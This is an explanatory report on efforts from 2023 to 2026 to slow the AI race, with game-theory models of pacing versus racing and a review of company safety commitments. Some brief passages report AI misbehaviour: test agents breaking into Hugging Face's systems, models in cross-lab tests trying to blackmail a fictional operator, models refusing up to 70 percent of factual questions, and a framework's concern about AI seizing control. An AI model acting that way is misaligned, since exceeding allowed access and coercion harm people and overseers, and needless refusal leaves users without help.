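In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools that could slow automated AI development across the industry. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and more people signed later. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

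The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but did not commit to using it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi stresses that this differs from the position of those calling for a pause, who want development to stop now.

A group of 22 researchers went into more detail that September. Chan and colleagues included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Their paper on an intelligence explosion appeared on September 28, the date of a report by Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. The measures they proposed, as summarized in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), fall under three aims:

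- Governments should be able to see how far the automation of AI research has gone. Auditors would work inside the companies, which would have to report figures such as the automated share of their research and how they divide their research spending.
- Governments should be able to control an acceleration. They could limit how fast capabilities grow, for instance, or monitor high-stakes experiments and stop them.
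- They should draw up emergency plans before an acceleration starts.

The authors left room for doubt, since a shortage of hardware or tasks that resist automation could slow an intelligence explosion or prevent one.

The chief executives' agreement was looser than any of these texts. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, quotes the central line of Amodei's September 12 essay: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman and Musk soon said they agreed. This came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They agreed on what ought to happen, but in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice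 as fast as a year before.

On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate essays within hours of each other. Amodei wanted Congress to write safety rules into law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that they did not say what role governments should have or what should happen to a company that broke the rules. Business Standard adds that neither company has clearly defined when a system becomes too capable to deploy.

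| Date | Statement | Who signed or spoke | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio; 31,810 names in one count | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4, with a government moratorium as the fallback |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio | That reducing the risk be a global priority; no particular action |
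| September 2025 | Red lines call | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organizations | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026; red lines left open |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice; 134,015 names in one count | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter | Amodei, Pachocki and over a thousand others at frontier developers | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI |
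| September 12, 2026 | Amodei's essay and the replies to it | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Slower progress; Amodei also wanted embedded evaluators and shared safety standards |
| September 28, 2026 | Paper on an intelligence explosion | Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, Horvitz and 17 others | Government oversight of automated AI research, means to control it and emergency plans |
| November 30, 2026 | Two company essays | Amodei; Altman and Brockman | Federal safety legislation (Amodei); limits on superintelligence (Altman and Brockman) |

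People inside the companies moved from naming a risk to asking for ways to slow their own work. The change is clearest at Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement in 2023. Three years later its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter and wrote that AI might be advancing faster than society was ready for. The requests overall did not get steadily bolder. None was for faster action than the one in the pause letter, and the call for a prohibition came before the employees' milder letter.

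The warnings also became more specific about what could cause a disaster. In 2023 the campaigners wanted to stop companies from training more powerful models. By 2026 the main concern was AI that builds better AI, which could speed up progress even at a company that never announced a larger model.

Fewer Chinese names appear on the more detailed requests. Chinese professors signed the extinction statement, and Chinese scholars and institutes were prominent in the red lines campaign. But the first 20 people on the employees' list all work for American companies or their affiliates, and the September paper lists 22 authors, none with a Chinese affiliation. The difference partly reflects whom the organizers approached. Still, when a proposal to slow down comes almost entirely from one side of a rivalry, the other side can more easily distrust it.

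### How broad is the agreement?

Some names appear on several of the table's eight entries, so the number of entries overstates the number of separate endorsers. Bengio's name is on five and Hinton's is on four. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley who also works at Meta, is on four. The large signature totals are hard to interpret because anyone with an internet connection can sign some of these texts. The superintelligence statement's count includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition. Signature lists also don't show how many people read a statement and declined to sign.

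In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the survey worded the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds nevertheless thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved a higher priority, but disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and opinions may have changed since because AI has become much more capable.

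Polls of the public find more support for restraint, though the results depend heavily on who asks and how. The Future of Life Institute released a national US poll when it launched the superintelligence statement. Hardin reports that 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this last result that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that claim, because the other 95 percent may want anything from modest rules to a permanent ban, or may have no opinion.

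The institute was also campaigning for the policy it asked about, so its figures need confirmation from pollsters with no position on it. The wording of the main result matters too. According to a summary posted beneath *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64 percent wanted to wait until superhuman AI is "proven" safe, which is a stricter test than scientific agreement. A respondent could easily accept one test and not the other.

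In an earlier poll, which the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023, 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. That worry is broader than extinction, since someone who expects mass unemployment could also say yes. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans are uneasy about advanced AI and would like governments to do more. They give much less evidence of how many would accept an agreement with China, or slower progress in medicine, in exchange for greater safety.

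### People who reject or discount the risk

Some well-known researchers think the danger is largely imaginary. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he took no part in the September paper, according to Jucan (2026), in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. LeCun has long argued that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate people, since its designers choose its goals. If he is wrong about scaling, his case rests entirely on the claim about goals, which assumes that designers can reliably give a system the goals they intend.

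The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that this will take decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly even when laboratories improve them quickly. That would give people time to notice and correct problems. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may develop AI, which they fear would concentrate power. Their argument is more persuasive about hospitals and law firms than about AI research itself, where developers can start using a new model the day they finish it.

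Another objection comes from people who think AI is already doing serious harm. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, they publicly criticized the letter, saying that it focused on imaginary future minds and distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing bias. They wanted more regulation of AI companies, so their absence from a list of signatories isn't evidence that they were content with the status quo.

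Many opponents of the July 2026 letter seem to differ from its signatories mainly in their forecasts. According to thezvi, when these opponents say they want AI to advance quickly, they mean fast progress of a fairly familiar kind. The signatories also want rapid progress, but fear a far more extreme acceleration once AI does the research. If so, evidence about automated research could eventually change some minds on either side.

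The most powerful dissenters object mainly to slowing down. President Trump pushed back on the September appeals, according to ABC News, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the claim that the industry needed to slow. David Sacks considers loss of control a real but exaggerated worry. All three could hold these positions while accepting that AI poses some danger, if they think the danger is smaller than the harm of losing a lead or forgoing the benefits.

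### Which governments have endorsed it

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. The United States, China, Britain and India were among them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had gone further two months earlier by quoting the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

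China has also acknowledged the danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, includes the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself and try to seize control from humans. A technical committee's text carries less weight than a speech by Xi Jinping, but it shows that the idea is not only Western.

American officials have taken different positions on AI. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", while the president was treating AI mainly as a race to win. An observer in Beijing could find official American statements to support the view that the US sees AI as a danger or the view that it sees AI as a race.

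Former officials speak more freely than serving ones. The red lines campaign lists 11 former heads of state and ministers among its supporters, including former presidents of Colombia and Ireland. Their support gives the campaign credibility, but they cannot commit a government to anything.

### What a signature commits someone to

People who signed the same text often wanted different things from it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence and described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He took it to require only adequate safety measures before developers went ahead. Other readers could reasonably understand "prohibition" to mean a ban.

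The employees' letter covers an even wider range of views. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 percent, and endorsed the letter as written but found its tone too mild. Dean Ball, another signatory, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Thomas and Ball could both support research into ways of slowing AI and still disagree completely about when to use them.

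People who want to reduce the risk of extinction can also disagree about how to do it. They may favor company policy, national law, a treaty or better technical research, and may think that some of these would make matters worse. Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement. In September 2026 Altman welcomed a federal safety framework but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation. Amodei wants legislation and opposes a general pause.

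InfoCom notes that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed the September paper in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. A chief executive who signs can at least change what the company does, but its shareholders and competitors still haven't agreed to anything.

Politicians tend to overlook these limits. In his August letter, Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that top scientists at their own companies had called for "a pause button", and demanded that the three pause AI development. He described the scientists' request fairly accurately, but they had asked governments to help create a way to pause and had not said that it was time to use it.

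John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the letter would help to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". People at each company would know that people at the others saw the problem too, and that the others knew this as well. He also hoped the laboratories would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

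## Whether public agreement about danger changes what rivals do

John Schulman hoped that the employees' letter would establish common knowledge, so he evidently expected people at rival companies to act differently once they had publicly agreed about a danger. A warning could have that effect if it persuaded a company's leaders that a race would harm them more than they had thought, or if they learned from it what their rivals believe. Leaders who worry in private may keep racing because they assume that nobody else is worried. Seeing who signed a warning could then change what they do, even if nobody's view of AI changes.

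Separate private warnings can't create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If an adviser privately told the head of every laboratory that automated AI research was becoming dangerous, all of them would know, but each could still wonder what the others had heard. A public letter removes that doubt, because everyone who reads it can see that the others can read it too.

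### A game with two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how both effects work. Two developers each choose whether to pace or race. If both pace, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, they get 5 each. Whenever anyone races, both also lose D, the expected loss from a disaster, which is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. One developer's payoffs are then:

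| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 6 | 2 − D |
| **Race** | 10 − D | 5 − D |

If D is below 4, racing leaves a developer better off whatever the other does (at exactly 4, racing and pacing tie against a rival that paces). Both developers therefore race and get 5 − D each, although each would get 6 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what most people mean when they say that nobody can risk stopping.

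When D is above 4, a developer that races against a pacing rival gets less than the 6 it would get by pacing. Pacing is now the best response to pacing, while racing is still the best response to racing. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each developer's choice depends on *q*, the chance that the other will pace. Pacing yields 6*q* + (2 − D)(1 − *q*) on average, and racing yields (10 − D)*q* + (5 − D)(1 − *q*). Pacing is better when *q* exceeds 3/(D − 1), which is 75% at D = 5, 60% at D = 6 and a third at D = 10.

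A larger D therefore helps in both ranges. It can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and after that it reduces the confidence each side needs in the other. But the required confidence never falls to zero, because a developer that paces while its rival races still faces the disaster and also loses the race.

Published models of the AI race have a similar threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, models two countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If only one country speeds up by neglecting safety, the slower one wins with a probability *x* of less than half. If either speeds up, both suffer harm of size *c*. Mutual restraint becomes stable once *c* is larger than (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), the expected gain from being the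 only one to speed up. If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, the threshold is 20. It would be much lower if the loser shared more of the benefits, or if neglecting safety saved little time.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of doom at which a mutual pause becomes stable. The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that real decision-makers might value winning very highly, for instance because they hope superintelligence will cure ageing in time for them, which would raise the threshold. Still, Amodei and Musk have both publicly given probabilities of 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good,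 they already prefer a mutual pause to racing alone and are held back by a lack of confidence in each other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about states. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. The paper argues that a race would be extremely dangerous on these assumptions, so states face a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race too. In a trust dilemma, that could prevent the better outcome, in which neither races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the opponent would race anyway.

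### When one side doubts the danger

Suppose one developer thinks D is 6 and the other thinks it is 2. The doubter races regardless. The worried developer can foresee this, so it does best to race too, which gives it a payoff of −1 instead of −4. In this example, convincing only one developer of the danger, however thoroughly, does not change what either one does.

Doubt about what the other side believes can do the same damage. Suppose both developers think that D is 6, but each sees a 50% chance that the other is a doubter. Even if every believer would pace, each developer would put the chance of the other pacing at only 50%, below the 60% it needs, so both would race even though they agree about the danger. In this case, both could pace if a public statement raised each side's estimate of the chance that the other is a believer from 50% to 70%.

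They would also have to trust each other to act on the belief. If each thought a believer would follow through only 80% of the time, the 70% would fall to 56% and both would race again. *Pacing the Frontier* made public both its signatories' worry and the pressure on their companies not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A competitor who read this would learn that OpenAI's staff believed in the danger and that OpenAI would probably race anyway. The signatories were right to ask for tools that would let everyone slow down together, because common knowledge of the danger wouldn't be enough if everyone also knew that nobody would slow down first.

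The country that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins. For evenly matched countries, a winner-take-all prize and little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once losing control of AI seems about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each country does best to pause even if the other races. Between those figures, the outcome depends on trust. When one country leads, its thresholds fall and the follower's rise, because the follower has more to gain by cutting corners. The two could therefore agree exactly on how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about whether to pause.

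### Can the danger cancel out?

In the right-hand column of the table, D appears in both rows, so a developer that is sure its rival will race compares 2 − D with 5 − D, and the size of D makes no difference. Tan (2025) builds a theory on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race where the opponent is already accelerating and each side must decide when to deploy AGI. Because a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, that harm cancels out of the decision. In this model, a greater danger deters nobody and widens the range of situations in which developers deploy even though the expected result is bad for everyone. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, when restraint is still possible.

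The cancellation depends on the disaster being equally likely whether one side races or both do. It fails if a second racer makes things much worse. Suppose that one racer causes an expected loss of 6 but two cause a loss of 10. A developer facing a racing rival then gets −4 by pacing and −5 by racing, so it does better by pacing even if its rival doesn't. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued along these lines in the summer of 2026, in a comment that thezvi quoted, and denied that the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the situation was so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on making AI more capable, and that one laboratory's stopping would make it easier for others to stop. thezvi wasn't ready to agree but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

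Tan's two remedies, liability that falls on the developer alone and a rule that makes the winner share the prize, don't require anyone to be persuaded of the danger. In the two-developer game, a penalty of more than 4 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the other side did and whatever either thought about D. The penalty would therefore work on sincere doubters, but only if someone had the authority to impose it, and nobody has that authority between two countries.

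### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race is ten years older than the extinction statement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be, instead of simply choosing whether to race. Their assumptions are as follows:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
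- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. If µ is large, skill matters more.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The authors call *e* enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

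They then calculate how safe the teams will be when no team can do better by changing its own safety level. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Its own carelessness therefore adds little to the harm it can expect, but a given cut in safety improves its chances of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. More teams reduce the danger, however, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.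 At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The result about information was unexpected. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has to cut its own safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, whereas a team that doesn't know any team's capability has no particular rival to stay ahead of. The information in this model is about who is ahead, not how frightened anyone is, so the result doesn't show that public warnings are dangerous.

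In the model, greater fear of disaster lowers enmity (*e*), which depends on how bad a disaster seems compared with losing. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, a rival's success at 5 and a disaster at 0, which makes *e* 0.5. If the team comes to think that a disaster would be worth −90, its *e* falls to 0.05, even though it likes its rival no better. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and µ = 2, the chance of disaster then falls from 23% to about 2.5%. So the model gives some support to having developers publish their fears, and much less to detailed public rankings of whose AI is best, though in practice companies publish both.

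No team in the model can decline to build AI, and each sets its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues therefore show how fear could make competing teams more careful, but not whether it could stop a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another race model to include risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

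### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk works well when people want to coordinate and have no reason to lie, as when two friends arrange where to meet. The AI race is a harder case because, in the two-developer game, a developer that races gains 5 if its rival paces instead of racing. A developer that secretly intends to race therefore has a reason to say that it will pace. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about assurance games in general in 1990.

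A company can doubt a rival's statement of alarm just as it can doubt a rival's promise, since a company that privately thinks D is 2 would benefit from persuading its rival that D is 6. The charge that Anthropic warns about AI to hold back competitors is a version of this worry. The assurance game requires common knowledge of what people actually believe, which is harder to create than common knowledge of what they say they believe.

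Costly signals are more convincing because an insincere speaker would be less willing to send them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a country that mobilizes troops in a crisis. The paper discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to "tie hands", which means arranging to face a penalty later for breaking one's word. A public pledge does this if voters or allies would punish the leader who broke it. Another method is to spend resources up front that one can't recover.

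Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with reassurance, and both apply to companies as well as countries. First, powerful AI might be so valuable that an aggressive actor would willingly accept the disadvantages of looking restrained until it was ahead, and then break its promise. Second, intentions change. A new chief executive or president may not share the predecessor's fears, and the same person may feel differently once victory is close. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the other side isn't sure that decisive superiority is possible, because even a modest signal might then be enough.

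The pause pledges that Senator Sanders considered broken give some idea of how much a public promise constrains a company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would pause whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta made comparable promises in 2025. In an August 2026 letter, which thezvi reproduced, Sanders quoted all three promises and told the companies to "stand by your words". OpenAI had recently locked down its new model, Astra, but according to thezvi it wasn't interested in an extended pause, and Altman still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI evidently preferred a senator's anger to a long delay. Still, Sanders could quote the promises only because the companies had made them in public.

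Experimental evidence also suggests that a rival's conduct may matter more than beliefs about risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers for a game of repeated choices between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. This chance was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the cap was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The most robust predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

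The researchers looked for this last pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs to be replicated. In the experiment, the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. Sharing the risk would weaken a player's selfish reasons for caution, so the experiment gives no reason to expect more restraint in the real race. If developers behave at all like these volunteers, a company that visibly delays a model will probably influence its rivals more than one that signs another letter.

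### Warnings as advertisements

People who hear warnings about superintelligence also learn how powerful it would be. A government warned that a technology could end human control of the world may conclude that it should get it first. In the two-developer game, a warning that raises D from 3 to 6 would normally turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the same warning also convinces both sides that a lone racer would gain 13 instead of 10, racing alone yields 7, more than the 6 from pacing together, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a warning helps depends on whether it raises the perceived danger by more than the perceived prize.

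There is some evidence that warnings about AI's dangers have encouraged rivals to race. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it. Rendall and colleagues describe how the danger can become an argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely, in part because a large lead would give it time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues also worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

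This objection is strongest against the early warnings, which came when few investors or officials had thought about AGI. By 2026 the products had made AI's power obvious, and the companies were advertising it themselves. The Chinese government and American investors were unlikely to learn much from another letter about extinction about what they could gain from AI. Talk of a race with China is now a more plausible cause of harm, and many of the people who talk that way are arguing against the warnings.

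### 2023: the statements and Bletchley

If the statements of 2023 caused governments to act, the action should have followed them, resembled what the signatories wanted, and been hard to explain without them. Roussel and colleagues write that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action". They cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government; the Bletchley summit in November; and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States then set up. Their evidence is that these steps came after the warnings. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so those two have some interest in believing the letter worked.

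The timing fits, at least for the British summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on June 7, 2023, eight days after the extinction statement appeared. He quoted the statement in a speech the week before the summit. The Bletchley Declaration also dealt with the kind of danger the statement's signatories had warned about.

But Britain had already put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable AI models in April, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the extinction statement. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 had shown millions of people what the new models could do. Those releases also prompted the pause letter, since its organizers set GPT-4 as the limit on how powerful new models should be and published the letter about a week after GPT-4 came out. If a jump in capabilities led both scientists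 to sign letters and governments to hold meetings, the letters would have come before the meetings even if no official had read them.

The new models probably put AI on governments' agendas, while the statements influenced which risks they discussed. Sunak might well have held a summit on AI without the statements, but he would have found it harder to devote it to catastrophe. The signatures of the laboratories' own leaders probably mattered most here, because officials could no longer dismiss the idea of catastrophe as an outsider's fantasy. There is no sign that the statements made developers slow down, and no leading developer paused after the pause letter asked them to.

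### 2026: the statements and the autumn measures

The 2026 case includes an accident as well as public statements. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The employees' letter appeared the same month. In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed that progress should be slower. That autumn, the US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Anthropic postponed a major training run.

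The accident explains at least one change better than the public agreement does. The chief executives did not make that agreement until September, but thezvi was already praising OpenAI in August for consciously slowing development. He also wrote that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details of the breach. Some of them had accepted for years that AI was dangerous in principle, but they had not known how poorly a leading laboratory had supervised its own systems.

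Senator Sanders gave both reasons in his August letter. He began with accidents and the use of AI to create new viruses, then cited the employees as expert confirmation that he was right to worry. His letter is only one politician's argument, but it suggests that an accident can make people want something done, and that experts' statements can then help them understand what the accident means and what to ask for.

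Rapid gains in capability probably contributed to both the Hugging Face breach and the number of people who signed the employees' letter. Matthew Rahtz, who works on capability evaluations at Google, signed the letter with the comment that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software. The same abilities made the breach possible.

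The form of the measures is another clue to what prompted them. Washington and Beijing did not take up the employees' request for tools to slow AI research. They agreed to tell each other about incidents, as one would expect governments to do after an accident. Scholars such as Xiao Qian had already suggested emergency contacts, so officials had a proposal ready to use. Anthropic's postponement looks more like what the signatories wanted. It also came several months after the breach, when Amodei had already publicly committed himself to slower progress. The statements are therefore a more plausible cause of the postponement than of the incident channel.

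In autumn 2025, the red lines call and the superintelligence statement both drew many signatures without an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, and no leading developer or major government visibly changed its plans in the following months. The comparison is rough, because both campaigns asked for international bans, which are much harder to grant than an incident channel, and the heads of the big American laboratories did not take part. But it is evidence against the idea that many signatures are enough to make rivals act.

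Tan predicted that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of the worst, would fail to deter a race. OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence against him, although the breach was far milder than the disasters he had in mind. His theory would also partly predict the slowdown, because much of the harm fell on OpenAI itself. A senator accused the company of breaking federal law, its customers had reason to doubt its competence, and it had to repair its own safeguards before it could safely continue. A developer in that position would want to slow down even if it didn't care about a shared catastrophe. OpenAI's rivals were harmed less, and ABC News reported that Anthropic was still accelerating in November.

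## Whether AI companies have accepted real limits

AI companies have been making joint promises since 2023, but most required little sacrifice. In 2026, two companies delayed valuable work of their own. Anthropic postponed training its next model that autumn, while the company's development work was speeding up. These promises and delays are real limits if they change what a company does and the company can't simply drop them when they become inconvenient.

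### Joint promises, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Nine more signed over the next year. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so these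 scores are better evidence that outsiders couldn't check than that the weights were unprotected.

Days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities they find in advanced models. This is cooperation in the narrow sense, because each member shares some private information because the others do too. The agreement doesn't limit what any of them builds.

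Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the more ambitious Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could meet the commitments by setting them high.

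In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published, none of them from a Chinese company. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Almost no company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development, the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without details of its safety tests. Google said it had honored them. The Seoul text asks for transparency but sets no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their reading.

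OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own tests for misbehavior on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

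For once, an outsider with the right expertise had checked a developer's models, but neither company had promised to change anything as a result. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the two companies may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. Tests on unreleased models would have been more useful, because a bad result could still have delayed a release.

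### The retreat from pausing

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Senator Sanders quoted the 2023 promise to the company in August, almost six months after the policy changed.

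The original promise was unusually demanding because it required Anthropic to stop even if every rival kept going. By June 2026 the company was arguing that a pause by one developer would only change who was ahead. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), it wrote instead that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, calls this a pledge that "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That forecast may well be right. But a conditional offer is the sensible one in an assurance game, and rivals would at least know what they would get in return for stopping.

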